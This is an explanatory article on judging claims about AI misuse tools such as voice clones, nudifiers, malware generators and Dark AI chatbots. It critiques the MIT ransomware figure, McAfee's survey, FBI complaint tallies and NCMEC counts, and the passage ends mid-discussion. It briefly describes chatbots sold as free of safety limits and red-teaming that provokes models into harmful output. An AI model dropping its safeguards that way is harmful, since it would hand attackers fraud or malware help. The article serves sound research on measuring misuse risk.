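# Claimed and measured capability of AI misuse tools

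## What a claim about an AI misuse tool asserts

An AI misuse tool is an AI program or online service that someone uses to defraud, abuse or attack other people. Some are built for this purpose, and others are ordinary products that criminals misuse. Journalists, security companies, campaigners and AI developers have made strong claims about what these tools let people do, and much of the argument is about four kinds of tool.

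A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. The user supplies a recording of that person and the words to speak, and the software returns the audio. A scammer can then call the person's mother, or the accounts department at the person's workplace, and ask for money.

A nudifier is an app or site that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. The image harms the person in the photo, usually a woman or girl. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped guide, describes abusers who use such images for blackmail and against their partners and classmates.

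A malware generator takes a request in everyday language and returns code for harmful software, such as programs that steal passwords or lock files until the owner pays. Criminals can try to coax such code out of a mainstream chatbot or pay for Dark AI, chatbots such as WormGPT that are sold to criminals as free of safety limits.

The last kind is a chatbot that might help someone build a biological weapon. The user asks a series of questions about obtaining, growing or altering a dangerous microbe, and the chatbot might give instructions, and advice when a step fails. Anyone the disease could reach is a possible victim.

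### Five claims in one headline

Take a headline such as "Criminals use AI to clone your grandchild's voice". A reader could come away believing any of five things:

1. The tool exists, and people can get hold of it.
2. It works when tested. This is a claim about **capability**: what a tool can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for harm.
3. It gives its user **uplift**: people do better at the harmful task with the tool than with what they already had, such as the internet.
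4. It is in wide use. This is a claim about **prevalence**: how often people use the tool for harm in a given population and period.
5. It causes added harm. The term for this is **marginal risk**: the harm a tool adds beyond what would have happened without it.

The five are roughly ordered, and evidence for one does not establish the next. For example, suppose a seller on a messaging app advertises Mockbird, a voice-cloning service at $40 a month, in a country where gangs make 50,000 calls a year pretending to be a grandchild in trouble.

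A reporter who finds the advertisement for Mockbird has shown that somebody wants to sell it. If she pays and receives a login, she has shown only slightly more, because the voice may be too flat and robotic to convince a grandmother that she is hearing her grandson, or the seller may be defrauding buyers.

Suppose a laboratory buys Mockbird, the voice-cloning service, clones the voices of twenty volunteers and plays the clips to their relatives, most of whom believe they are hearing the real person. This shows that Mockbird can imitate voices convincingly. Listening tests like this measure capability, as do audits, in which testers run an app on prepared images, and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. None of them shows that swindlers earn more with the tool. The old method was to sob down a bad phone line, say "Grandma, it's me", and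 let her supply the name. If that brought in money on 2 calls in 100, and calls with Mockbird do the same, the swindlers have gained nothing by buying it.

A test of how convincing AI-written scam emails are may measure a quality that scammers do not want. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people answer.

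Experimenters measure uplift by giving one group the tool, giving another group only what it would have had anyway, and comparing how they perform. Suppose callers with Mockbird now succeed 4 times in 100. Even so, almost nobody may be using it, because finding a clean recording of a particular grandchild takes an hour, while dialling the next number on the list takes a minute.

Victim surveys, police counts and the gangs' own records are evidence of prevalence. Even if they showed that Mockbird was used in half of the 50,000 calls, total losses might not have changed. Banks may have begun to hold large transfers by elderly customers for a day. The gangs may only be able to cash out through the few hundred borrowed bank accounts they control, so that better calls produce money they cannot collect. Or the gangs may have given up a fake-parcel scam that paid just as well. To establish added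 harm, an investigator needs figures for total losses, over time or across places, and a defensible account of what would have happened without the tool.

The order of the steps is not strict. A chatbot that helped one group start an epidemic once would have a prevalence close to zero but a larger marginal risk than all scams combined. Risk assessors therefore treat frequency and consequences separately, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda object to papers that treat a model's success on a hacking task as direct evidence of risk. They argue that a capability score only partly indicates how often a tool will be misused, which also depends on whether the tool saves criminals money, lets them reach more targets, requires little skill and gets past existing defences.

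### Better than what?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure of uplift, the ratio of what people achieve with the AI tool to what they achieve without it:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people alone}}$$

"Alone" here still includes search engines, documentation and whatever else a motivated person would have available. A U of 1 means the tool added nothing. Mockbird, which raised success from 2 calls in 100 to 4, has a U of 2. If people could not do the task at all without the tool, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as an alarm that the tool has turned someone harmless into a threat.

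The ratio is useful for comparing unlike tasks, but it doesn't show absolute size. A tool that raises success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 has the same U as one that raises it from 10% to 50%. An infinite ratio from a small trial is also unreliable, because ten people all failing without AI does not prove that an eleventh would have failed too.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want every experiment to include a third group, in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. They criticize much existing safety testing for having no baseline. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output, and they usually stop once the harmful text appears, without checking whether a person could act on it or could have found the same information with a web search.

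"Doing better" can also mean several things. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates efficacy uplift (each attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (the attacker can launch more attacks) and target uplift (the attacker can go after richer and better-defended victims). Mockbird, for example, doubles the yield of a call but reduces the number of calls a gang can make in a day, so it gives uplift per call but may lower the gang's yield per hour.

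Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's AI institute uses the term to mean help to bad actors with real-world harmful tasks. Anthropic applies it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. Two companies could therefore both report "no significant uplift" and have measured different things. There is also no agreed standard for how much uplift is a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety rules, which set the danger threshold at "material uplift"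 beyond publicly available research or tools, and notes that the company never specifies what counts as material.

### Marginal risk, base rates and attribution

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of marginal risk in this debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. A model is open if its developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without supervision. In the first three of the method's six steps, the analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without the new model, and describes existing defences. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties.

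Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They do not call those studies wrong, but argue that researchers had been talking past each other. For example, one team shows that a chatbot can accurately describe a dangerous pathogen, and another correctly replies that the same facts are already on the internet.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the reference point. A new model may add a good deal of risk compared with a world without chatbots, but almost none compared with last month's model. Over a long run of releases, these small additions can still add up to a large increase. Anyone who calls a marginal risk "low" should therefore say what they are comparing it with.

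Part of that comparison is the **base rate**, meaning how common an event already is. Before Mockbird launched, the base rate for the fake-grandchild calls was 1,000 thefts a year, from 50,000 calls with 2 successes per 100. A story about 1,000 robbed grandparents in the year of the launch would therefore describe no change. The base rate is unusually hard to observe in hacking. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by a threat analyst with more than a decade's experience, complains that very few people see inside criminals' operations, so most speculate about what AI will automate without knowing what criminals had already automated.

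**Attribution** is the decision, often made on thin evidence, to count an incident as caused or assisted by AI. When few incidents involve AI, even a small rate of false attribution can greatly inflate the count. Suppose Mockbird is behind only 1% of the 50,000 calls, or 500. Suppose also that everyone who received a cloned call recognises it afterwards, while 5% of the others, having read the news, wrongly believe that they heard a clone too. That makes 2,475 mistaken reports on top of 500 correct ones, so a survey would put the prevalence at about 6%, six times the true figure. Surveys can also undercount, because victims may never suspect a good clone. Some victims who know about the fraud don't report it, and Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

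### Who makes the claims

Security vendors sell more protection when a threat is frightening, but they also see attacks that nobody else sees, so their reports can't be ignored. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, write that case studies from vendors and the security press are useful for illustrating a threat but carry "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". Vendors mostly do not publish the underlying data. A vendor that exaggerates risks its reputation with expert customers, though perhaps not with the larger number who cannot check its claims.

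Campaigners want laws, funding and attention for victims, and are often the first people victims contact. A large number helps their cause until someone discredits it. Police forces argue for budgets and legal powers, and a public warning has little downside for them, but a high count of unsolved cases reflects badly on the force that publishes it. Journalists need something new, so they have little reason to report that an old scam continues. They also obtain documents that no company would have released.

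Academics gain from a striking demonstration, and arranging one in a laboratory is far easier than studying working criminals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw a warning from a neighbouring field, where a 2013 paper on adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that make an AI system misread them) had more than 18,000 citations by the time they wrote. They could point to no documented case of a criminal using the technique in its mathematical form to do harm in a working system. Hughes and colleagues likewise argue that experiments in which researchers talk a chatbot out of its safety rules are a poor guide to what criminals will bother to do, because experienced people run them in well-equipped laboratories.

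AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate danger. Hughes and colleagues borrow the word "criti-hype" for talk of danger that makes a technology look powerful, draws in investors and encourages rules that only large firms can afford to follow. This motive applies best to grand, future dangers. When people are already misusing a company's own product, the company has reason to play the danger down. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that those best placed to see the risks of AI products in daily use have "economic and reputational incentives to underplay them", and that the same companies hold the usage records outsiders would need to assess those risks.

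In the dispute over the chatbot Grok, more than one side has a motive to shape its claims. In January 2026 Grok's owner, Elon Musk, wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", as Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026) reports. His statement covers only what he knew, and could be true however many such images Grok had generated. In November the states of Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and affiliated companies over sexualised images, including images of children. Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safeguards, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. A company spokesperson answered that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the image generator earlier in the year and that the company had promptly tightened its protections.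 Because the states and the company are opponents in a lawsuit, neither account can substitute for a count of the images.

An example from advertising shows how such a dispute can remain unresolved. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Reuters articles on internal Meta documents, which projected that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue, or some $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta's spokesman called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to provide it, so outsiders could not check the correction. He may well be right that the first estimate was too high; he said staff had made it to validate planned anti-fraud spending, which would have given them a reason to count generously.

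### Errors in both directions

Knowing who made a claim therefore does not establish whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. Either error can do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The same story can also overstate how many criminals use a tool and understate how well it works.

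Measurements can also understate or overstate what a tool can do. A benchmark run tests a model in one set-up, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that a determined attacker might build a better one, so the score may be too low. A study with volunteers may give too high a result, because people in a quiet room with a prepared task may do better than a criminal with a bad phone line and a suspicious victim.

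## Surveys and vendor statistics

Many of the percentages in news stories about AI crime come from surveys or from security companies' tallies of the attacks they track. These exact-looking figures depend on decisions that most readers never see, such as what counts as "using AI". Two of the best-known claims are that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks and that one adult in four has encountered a voice-cloning scam or knows someone who has. The original documents contain enough detail to reconstruct both figures.

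### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In a working paper of April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, attributed 80.83% of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks to gangs that use AI. Two of the four authors worked at Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school, and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for managing cyber risk. They labelled eight gangs "AI-enabled", gave a source for each label and added up the gangs' attacks:

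| Gang | Attacks | Source for the "AI-enabled" label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page warning of AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
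| Funksec | 74 | Security company's report on the gang's use of AI |
| Total | 2,272 | |

Dividing 2,272 by 2,811 gives 80.83%. The 2,272 includes every attack by a labelled gang, whether or not anyone used AI in it. If one LockBit member had used a chatbot once to correct a ransom note's English, all 815 LockBit attacks would have counted.

Little evidence supports the labels. Four of them rest on advisories from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories in the paper mentions AI. Those four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, about three quarters. The page on Akira is a forecast for 2025, but the attacks date from 2024. Only the Funksec source's title describes the gang as already powered by AI, and Funksec's 74 attacks are 2.6% of the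 total.

The denominator is also odd, because the 2,811 attacks are only those of ten selected gangs. Further on, Siegel and colleagues list these gangs' attacks by year, and the 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. (The two lists swap the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta, which doesn't affect the sum.) The 539 "non-AI" attacks are those of the two gangs missing from the shorter list, Play (340) and Medusa (199). But the longer list puts all ten gangs under the heading "AI Associated", which would make the share 100%.

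The paper also changes the meaning of a statistic about phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a security company's press release, whose headline announces a 1,265% increase in all phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, whether or not AI wrote them.

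### From working paper to headline

The wording of the 80% claim became stronger as it spread. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which is a claim about gangs, but the summary said "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". MIT Sloan then published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which excerpts a report by The Register. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". On the same day, Çelebi (2025) added in *MIT Sloan: 80% of ransomware attacks use AI* that only 20% of attacks "remain non-AI-based". TechRadar put the remainder in a headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*. That 20% was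 Play and Medusa, which none of these writers seems to have noticed.

Public criticism came in late October. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", as Gooding reports. He pointed out that CISA had never said the gang REvil used AI to set its ransom demands, and that REvil was operating before the boom in generative AI. The paper also names Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as an example of AI-powered ransomware, though it credits Emotet only with "AI-like features" in the same passage. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, objected that the paper's definition included any gang known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that the paper never explained how this was known. He added that several of the gangs in the paper had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed.

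Hutchins also wrote that he had personally tracked many of these gangs and could testify that they did not use AI. That is harder to establish than his other points, because an outside analyst can study a gang's malware and how it entered a network, but will rarely see whether someone in the gang asked a chatbot for help. Beaumont made a better argument, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that companies that respond to break-ins kept finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Gangs could still have used AI for smaller jobs, but it had not become the usual way to break into a network. His evidence is from 2025 and doesn't show what gangs were doing a year later.

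MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place described the paper as "being updated based on some recent reviews", and that Siegel promised a new version as fast as possible. His summary of the paper's main points was much weaker than a percentage with two decimal places: AI use in ransomware is increasing, "we should find a way to measure it", and companies can prepare now.

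No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared. The centre's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025 (Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, 2025) covers its recent research but doesn't mention one. MIT Sloan retitled its own article and removed the statistic. In May 2026, an editor's note on that article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still described the paper as "being updated". The same TechRadar journalist wrote the original story and the one about the withdrawal, and Pixel Envy found that TechRadar had not corrected the first.

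Critics also objected to the paper's commercial ties. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* relays the complaint that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board. These ties may explain why nobody caught the problem earlier, but the table would be just as weak without them.

Similar figures keep appearing, such as the one in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026). "Linked" could mean that investigators found AI-written code in each attack, or that the gangs had some association with AI, as in the 2025 paper, and a reader needs to know which before using the number. Other statistics measure opinion. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the vendor CrowdStrike, in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. This is good evidence that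 security leaders were worried. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports on a survey of victims, who are closer to the event. But a victim sees locked files and a ransom demand, and would have to guess how the same attack would have gone without AI.

IBM's research found that attackers used AI tools in 16% of data breaches, mostly to write phishing emails or impersonate people, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI becomes a weapon in the cybersecurity arms race*. That is far lower than 80%, but the two figures cover different crimes, so neither can be used to correct the other. The 16% figure is at least a share of breaches, although it still depends on someone's judgment of which emails AI wrote.

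### One adult in four

The voice-cloning figure comes from McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud. For McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a market research company emailed invitations to an online questionnaire and collected 7,054 responses from adults in seven countries between 13 and 19 April 2023. The question was "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Ten per cent said it had happened to them, and 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. McAfee added these percentages together and announced "1 in 4 Adults Impacted" in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*.

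Each country supplied about 1,000 respondents, so the "global" figure is an equally weighted average of seven countries. India raises that average, with 47% of its respondents giving one of the two positive answers, compared with an average of about 22% in the other six countries.

The larger problem is "someone I know", because this answer depends on how many people the respondent knows. Let $p$ be the share of people who have met the scam, and $n$ the number of others whose experience a respondent would hear about. If cases are spread at random, the chance that a respondent knows at least one is

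$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each person knows 150 others. A yes rate of 15% then requires

$$p = 1-0.85^{1/150} \approx 0.0011$$

or about 0.1%, roughly one person in 900. The true prevalence would be higher if people don't always tell their friends, or if victims cluster in the same families. If a respondent would hear about only 15 of the 150, for example, the same 15% implies a prevalence of about 1%. McAfee's respondents weren't asked how many people they knew or what those people told them, so the answer can't be turned into a prevalence without guessing.

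The formula also provides a check on the 10% who said it had happened to them. If one person in ten had really encountered a voice clone, almost everyone with 150 acquaintances would know such a person. For only 15% to know one, the average respondent would have to hear about fewer than two other people's experiences. Embarrassment keeps some victims quiet, but people who saw through the call have reason to talk about it. More likely, many of the 10% had encountered some other scam.

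The reported losses support the same conclusion. McAfee reports that 77% of victims lost money, and that more than a third lost over $1,000. In the United States, 14% of respondents said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam, which would be 35 million of the country's 250 million adults. If the overall shares apply there, about 27 million Americans had lost money to cloned voices, and those who lost over $1,000 had lost at least $9 billion in total. Yet McAfee also describes the threat as new in the first months of 2023, and puts US losses to all imposter scams in 2022 at $2.6 billion. The 2022 figure omits unreported losses, but it is still hard to see how one new kind of scam could have cost victims more than three times as much in a few months.

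Respondents had no clear way to know that a voice was synthetic. A woman who gets a call from her "grandson" and then finds the real one safe at home learns that the caller was an impostor, but not whether she heard software or a young man putting on a voice. In the same survey, 70% said they couldn't tell a cloned voicemail from a real one or weren't sure they could. McAfee says a near-perfect imitation may be unnecessary because a frightened listener's brain fills in the rest. If so, the fact that a caller sounded just like a relative is poor evidence that the voice was cloned.

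The victims' stories in the report have the same weakness. McAfee took them from reader comments on a US Federal Trade Commission article, not from its survey. One man describes two frightening calls from someone who claimed to have spoken to Grandma two weeks earlier, though she had been dead for years. He does not say the voice sounded familiar.

The one-in-four figure has since reappeared as a stronger claim. OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that deepfake calls targeted a quarter of Americans in a single year, whereas the 2023 figure included people who only knew a victim. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD adds that entries do not represent its official views. A researcher counting database entries would record all of those calls as one incident.

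### Why loss surveys err upward

Complaints about crime surveys are older than AI voice scams. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined estimates of what online crime costs and argued that they err upward. To estimate a national total, a pollster adds up the losses that respondents claim and scales the sum to the population:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{population}}{\text{respondents}} \times \text{sum of claimed losses}$$

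In a survey of 1,000 people representing 250 million adults, each respondent stands for 250,000 people. One person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $12.5 billion to the national estimate. Florêncio and Herley use a population of 200 million and get $10 billion. No false answer of the same size can cancel this error, because nobody can report a loss of minus $50,000. Most respondents have lost nothing, so any mistake they make can only raise the estimate.

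In 2006 the FTC surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft and threw out two answers, one of them a claimed loss of $999,999 through "theft of intellectual property". Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses and roughly tripled the total. Even with such checks, the FTC's estimates went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. Identity theft itself is unlikely to have changed that much.

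The estimate is less reliable when losses are very uneven. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if a crime affects 2% of people and its losses are as concentrated as US wealth, a survey of 1,000 people will find 20 victims, one of whom will account for about half of the estimate. They suggest comparing the mean loss with the median. A mean more than about 4 times the median, the ratio for US wealth, is a sign that an ordinary sample is too small. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found a mean of about $16.8 million and a median of about $108,000 in a database of cyber losses, a ratio of roughly 160.

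The upward bias that Florêncio and Herley describe comes from wrong answers, not from the concentration of losses in a few cases. If everyone answered truthfully, most small surveys would miss the few enormous losses and come out too low, while an occasional one would include such a loss and come out far too high. But concentration does make it hard to tell a wrong answer from a real but rare large loss.

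They also show how a survey can miscount victims. If victims are keener than others to answer a survey about their crime, and the crime is rare, then

$$\text{estimated rate} \approx \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{response rate of victims}}{\text{response rate of others}}$$

If half of the victims reply to a survey but only a tenth of everyone else does, the survey overestimates the share of victims by a factor of about five. Florêncio and Herley suspect this kind of bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner, which found a victim rate ten times that of estimates made without surveys.

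Some respondents also lie, misremember or misunderstand the question. When the crime is rare, their false reports can outnumber the true ones, as in the Mockbird example. At a prevalence of 0.1%, McAfee's 7,054 respondents would include about seven real cases, and a 1% error rate would add about 70 false ones. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the false reports increase in proportion to the real ones. The usual margin of error, which for McAfee's 10% would be less than one percentage point, accounts only for chance in the selection of respondents, not for any of these problems.

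### When a survey is the best source

Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the cybercrime surveys of their day. Adam Shostack, a security author who had also called such surveys too flawed to use as evidence, welcomed the paper in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2011). He wanted to keep "a small exception", however. There is a good case for one, because the worst errors arise when researchers extrapolate a national total from a few large losses, or ask about something rare that respondents can't observe. Surveys of common experiences that people notice for themselves avoid both problems.

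Surveys are almost the only source of data on some experiences. The FBI's complaint totals include only people who complained, and many teenagers whose classmates make fake nudes of them never go to the police, so researchers have to ask them. Surveys can also measure what share of victims reported the crime, which an analyst needs to interpret any official count, and they are the natural way to measure awareness. McAfee's finding that 36% of adults had never heard of AI voice scams is probably more reliable than its figure for how many had encountered one, since people know whether they have heard of something.

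A better voice-scam survey would ask respondents only about what they could know: whether someone had phoned them in the past year pretending to be a relative and asking for money, whether the voice sounded like that relative, and how much they sent. It would leave out friends' experiences, publish the median loss beside the mean, and check the largest claims. It would also need a very large sample. Florêncio and Herley cite a US Department of Justice survey of identity theft in which only about 113 of 56,480 respondents (about 0.2%) had responded to a phishing email or phone call. They calculated that measuring phishing as accurately as credit-card fraud would take more than a million respondents.

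The answers would still not reveal which callers used software, but they could show whether calls in a familiar voice were becoming more common. This would only work if the question stayed the same every year and respondents made mistakes about as often. Heavy news coverage of voice cloning could make mistakes more frequent by leading more people to remember an ordinary scam call as a clone.

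## Official counts of AI fraud and AI abuse images

Official counts add up complaints or reports that people have filed, whereas surveys extrapolate from a small sample to a whole country. But someone also has to decide whether AI played a part in each case, often with no way of knowing, and the total includes their wrong guesses. Two American counts, the FBI's of complaints about online crime and a child-protection nonprofit's of reports of child sexual exploitation, show how much this matters.

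### The FBI's $893 million

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, takes complaints from the public online and publishes yearly totals. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the centre's 25 years to have a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press article. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of about $893 million. That was 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion lost.

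| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to firms) | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
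| Fake jobs and job applicants | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |
| Other listed types | 4,130 | $63.5 million | |
| No listed type | 8,868 | $94.8 million | |
| Total | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes fake videos of celebrities and executives endorsing worthless investments, and scammers who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once. Losses from investment fraud are large with or without AI, averaging about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 in all investment complaints. AI's share of losses is about twice its share of complaints mainly because investment fraud makes up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

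Calls from a "relative" in trouble are the best-known use of voice clones, but they account for less than 1% of the $893 million. The FBI classes them as confidence scams and says that victims claimed losses of over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025. Its wording doesn't make clear whether that figure includes calls in which nobody suspected a clone. Yet AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, mentions these calls first when it explains the $893 million. The answers to McAfee's 2023 survey implied that Americans had lost at least $9 billion to cloned voices. Even if the FBI heard about only 1% of the losses to distress calls, the true figure for 2025 would still be only about $500 million.

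Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints to the FBI (0.4%) mentioned AI, whereas the withdrawn MIT paper put the share of AI-driven ransomware attacks at 80%. The FBI's figure isn't a good estimate either, since victims can rarely tell whether the attackers used AI.

### How a complaint gets the AI label

The FBI's definition of "AI Related" is "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." The label is a descriptor, which identifies the tool or medium of a crime. In a footnote to its state tables, IC3 says it uses descriptors "for tracking purposes only". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can adjust the crime type and the loss. The FBI does not describe any check on whether the criminal really used AI.

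If a retired man loses $80,000 on a fake trading site and writes in his complaint that the woman who befriended him online "was probably AI", his complaint meets the definition and the whole $80,000 goes into the AI total. But a person may have written the messages. According to the FBI, the gangs behind most cryptocurrency investment scams are based in Southeast Asia and use trafficked people as forced labour. As written, the definition also covers a victim who bought into a fake "AI trading robot", where AI was only the sales pitch.

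Even if such mistakes are rare, they could make up much of the count. If one complainant in a hundred wrongly blamed AI, that would produce about 10,000 complaints, or 45% of those counted as AI-related.

Other errors lower the count. A victim may not realize that a scammer used a chatbot to write flawless English, and so may leave AI out of the complaint. Many victims never file a complaint. The ransomware figures also omit businesses that go directly to an FBI field office, and some businesses that do file complaints don't state their losses.

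The crime types listed in the AI section of the FBI's report add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints (40% of the total) and $95 million without a listed type. Some of these complaints may belong to a class called "No Lead Value", which appears in IC3's state tables but not in the annual report. If so, investigators had nothing to follow up in many of the AI-related complaints. That class probably doesn't explain the $95 million, however, because it has no losses in the table for Alabama residents over 60.

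The report also can't show whether AI fraud is growing. IC3 did not use the AI descriptor in 2023 or 2024, so there are no earlier figures to compare with 2025. Even a higher figure for 2026 could reflect news coverage rather than more crime.

### Is the figure a floor?

SecureWorld wrote that the $893 million "is a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI encourages this reading by comparing the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and concluding that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". This doesn't follow, because the gap would be just as large if none of the other scammers had used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, although the FBI wrote only of a "reported" link.

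A few symbols help to test the claim. Let $A$ be the true losses to crimes in which the criminal used AI, $r$ the share of those losses that victims report to the FBI, and $m$ the share of the reported losses for which the complaint mentions AI. Let $F$ be the losses in complaints that mention AI wrongly. The FBI's figure $C$ is then

$$C = r\,m\,A + F$$

and the true losses are larger than the FBI's figure whenever

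$$\frac{F}{C} < 1 - r\,m$$

If victims report half of their losses and mention AI in half of those cases, $rm$ is one quarter. The true total would then exceed $893 million unless mistaken complaints made up more than three quarters of that sum. If victims report less or notice AI less often, that share would have to be even larger. The press claim is therefore probably right about the total lost in crimes where somebody used AI, but it rests on a guess that missed losses outweigh mistaken complaints, and nobody has established that the reported $893 million is real.

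The claim is much weaker as a statement about marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI adds. A gang that uses a chatbot to translate its messages might have stolen the same $145,000 with a human translator, but the FBI's AI total includes the victim's entire loss. The added harm could therefore be far below $893 million, and complaints alone aren't enough to estimate it.

### A flood of AI-generated images

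The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a nonprofit that the US Congress established to receive reports of child sexual exploitation and pass them to the police. When American companies become aware of suspected abuse images, they must report them to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

In July 2025 it told The New York Times that there had been 485,000 reports in the first half of the year. The newspaper's article, reprinted in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), called them reports of AI-generated material and wrote of an "explosion". It attributed 380,000 of the reports to Amazon, 75,000 to OpenAI and fewer than 30 to Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

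The ranking should have raised doubts, because Amazon was not the leading name in image generation. People can run Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known image generators, on their own computers, where no company sees or reports the results. A senior NCMEC official told the newspaper that the companies with the most reports are typically the ones that look hardest.

The newspaper corrected the article a day later, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material). The newspaper now said that the 485,000 also included attempts to create such material, but that description was still wrong for most of the 485,000.

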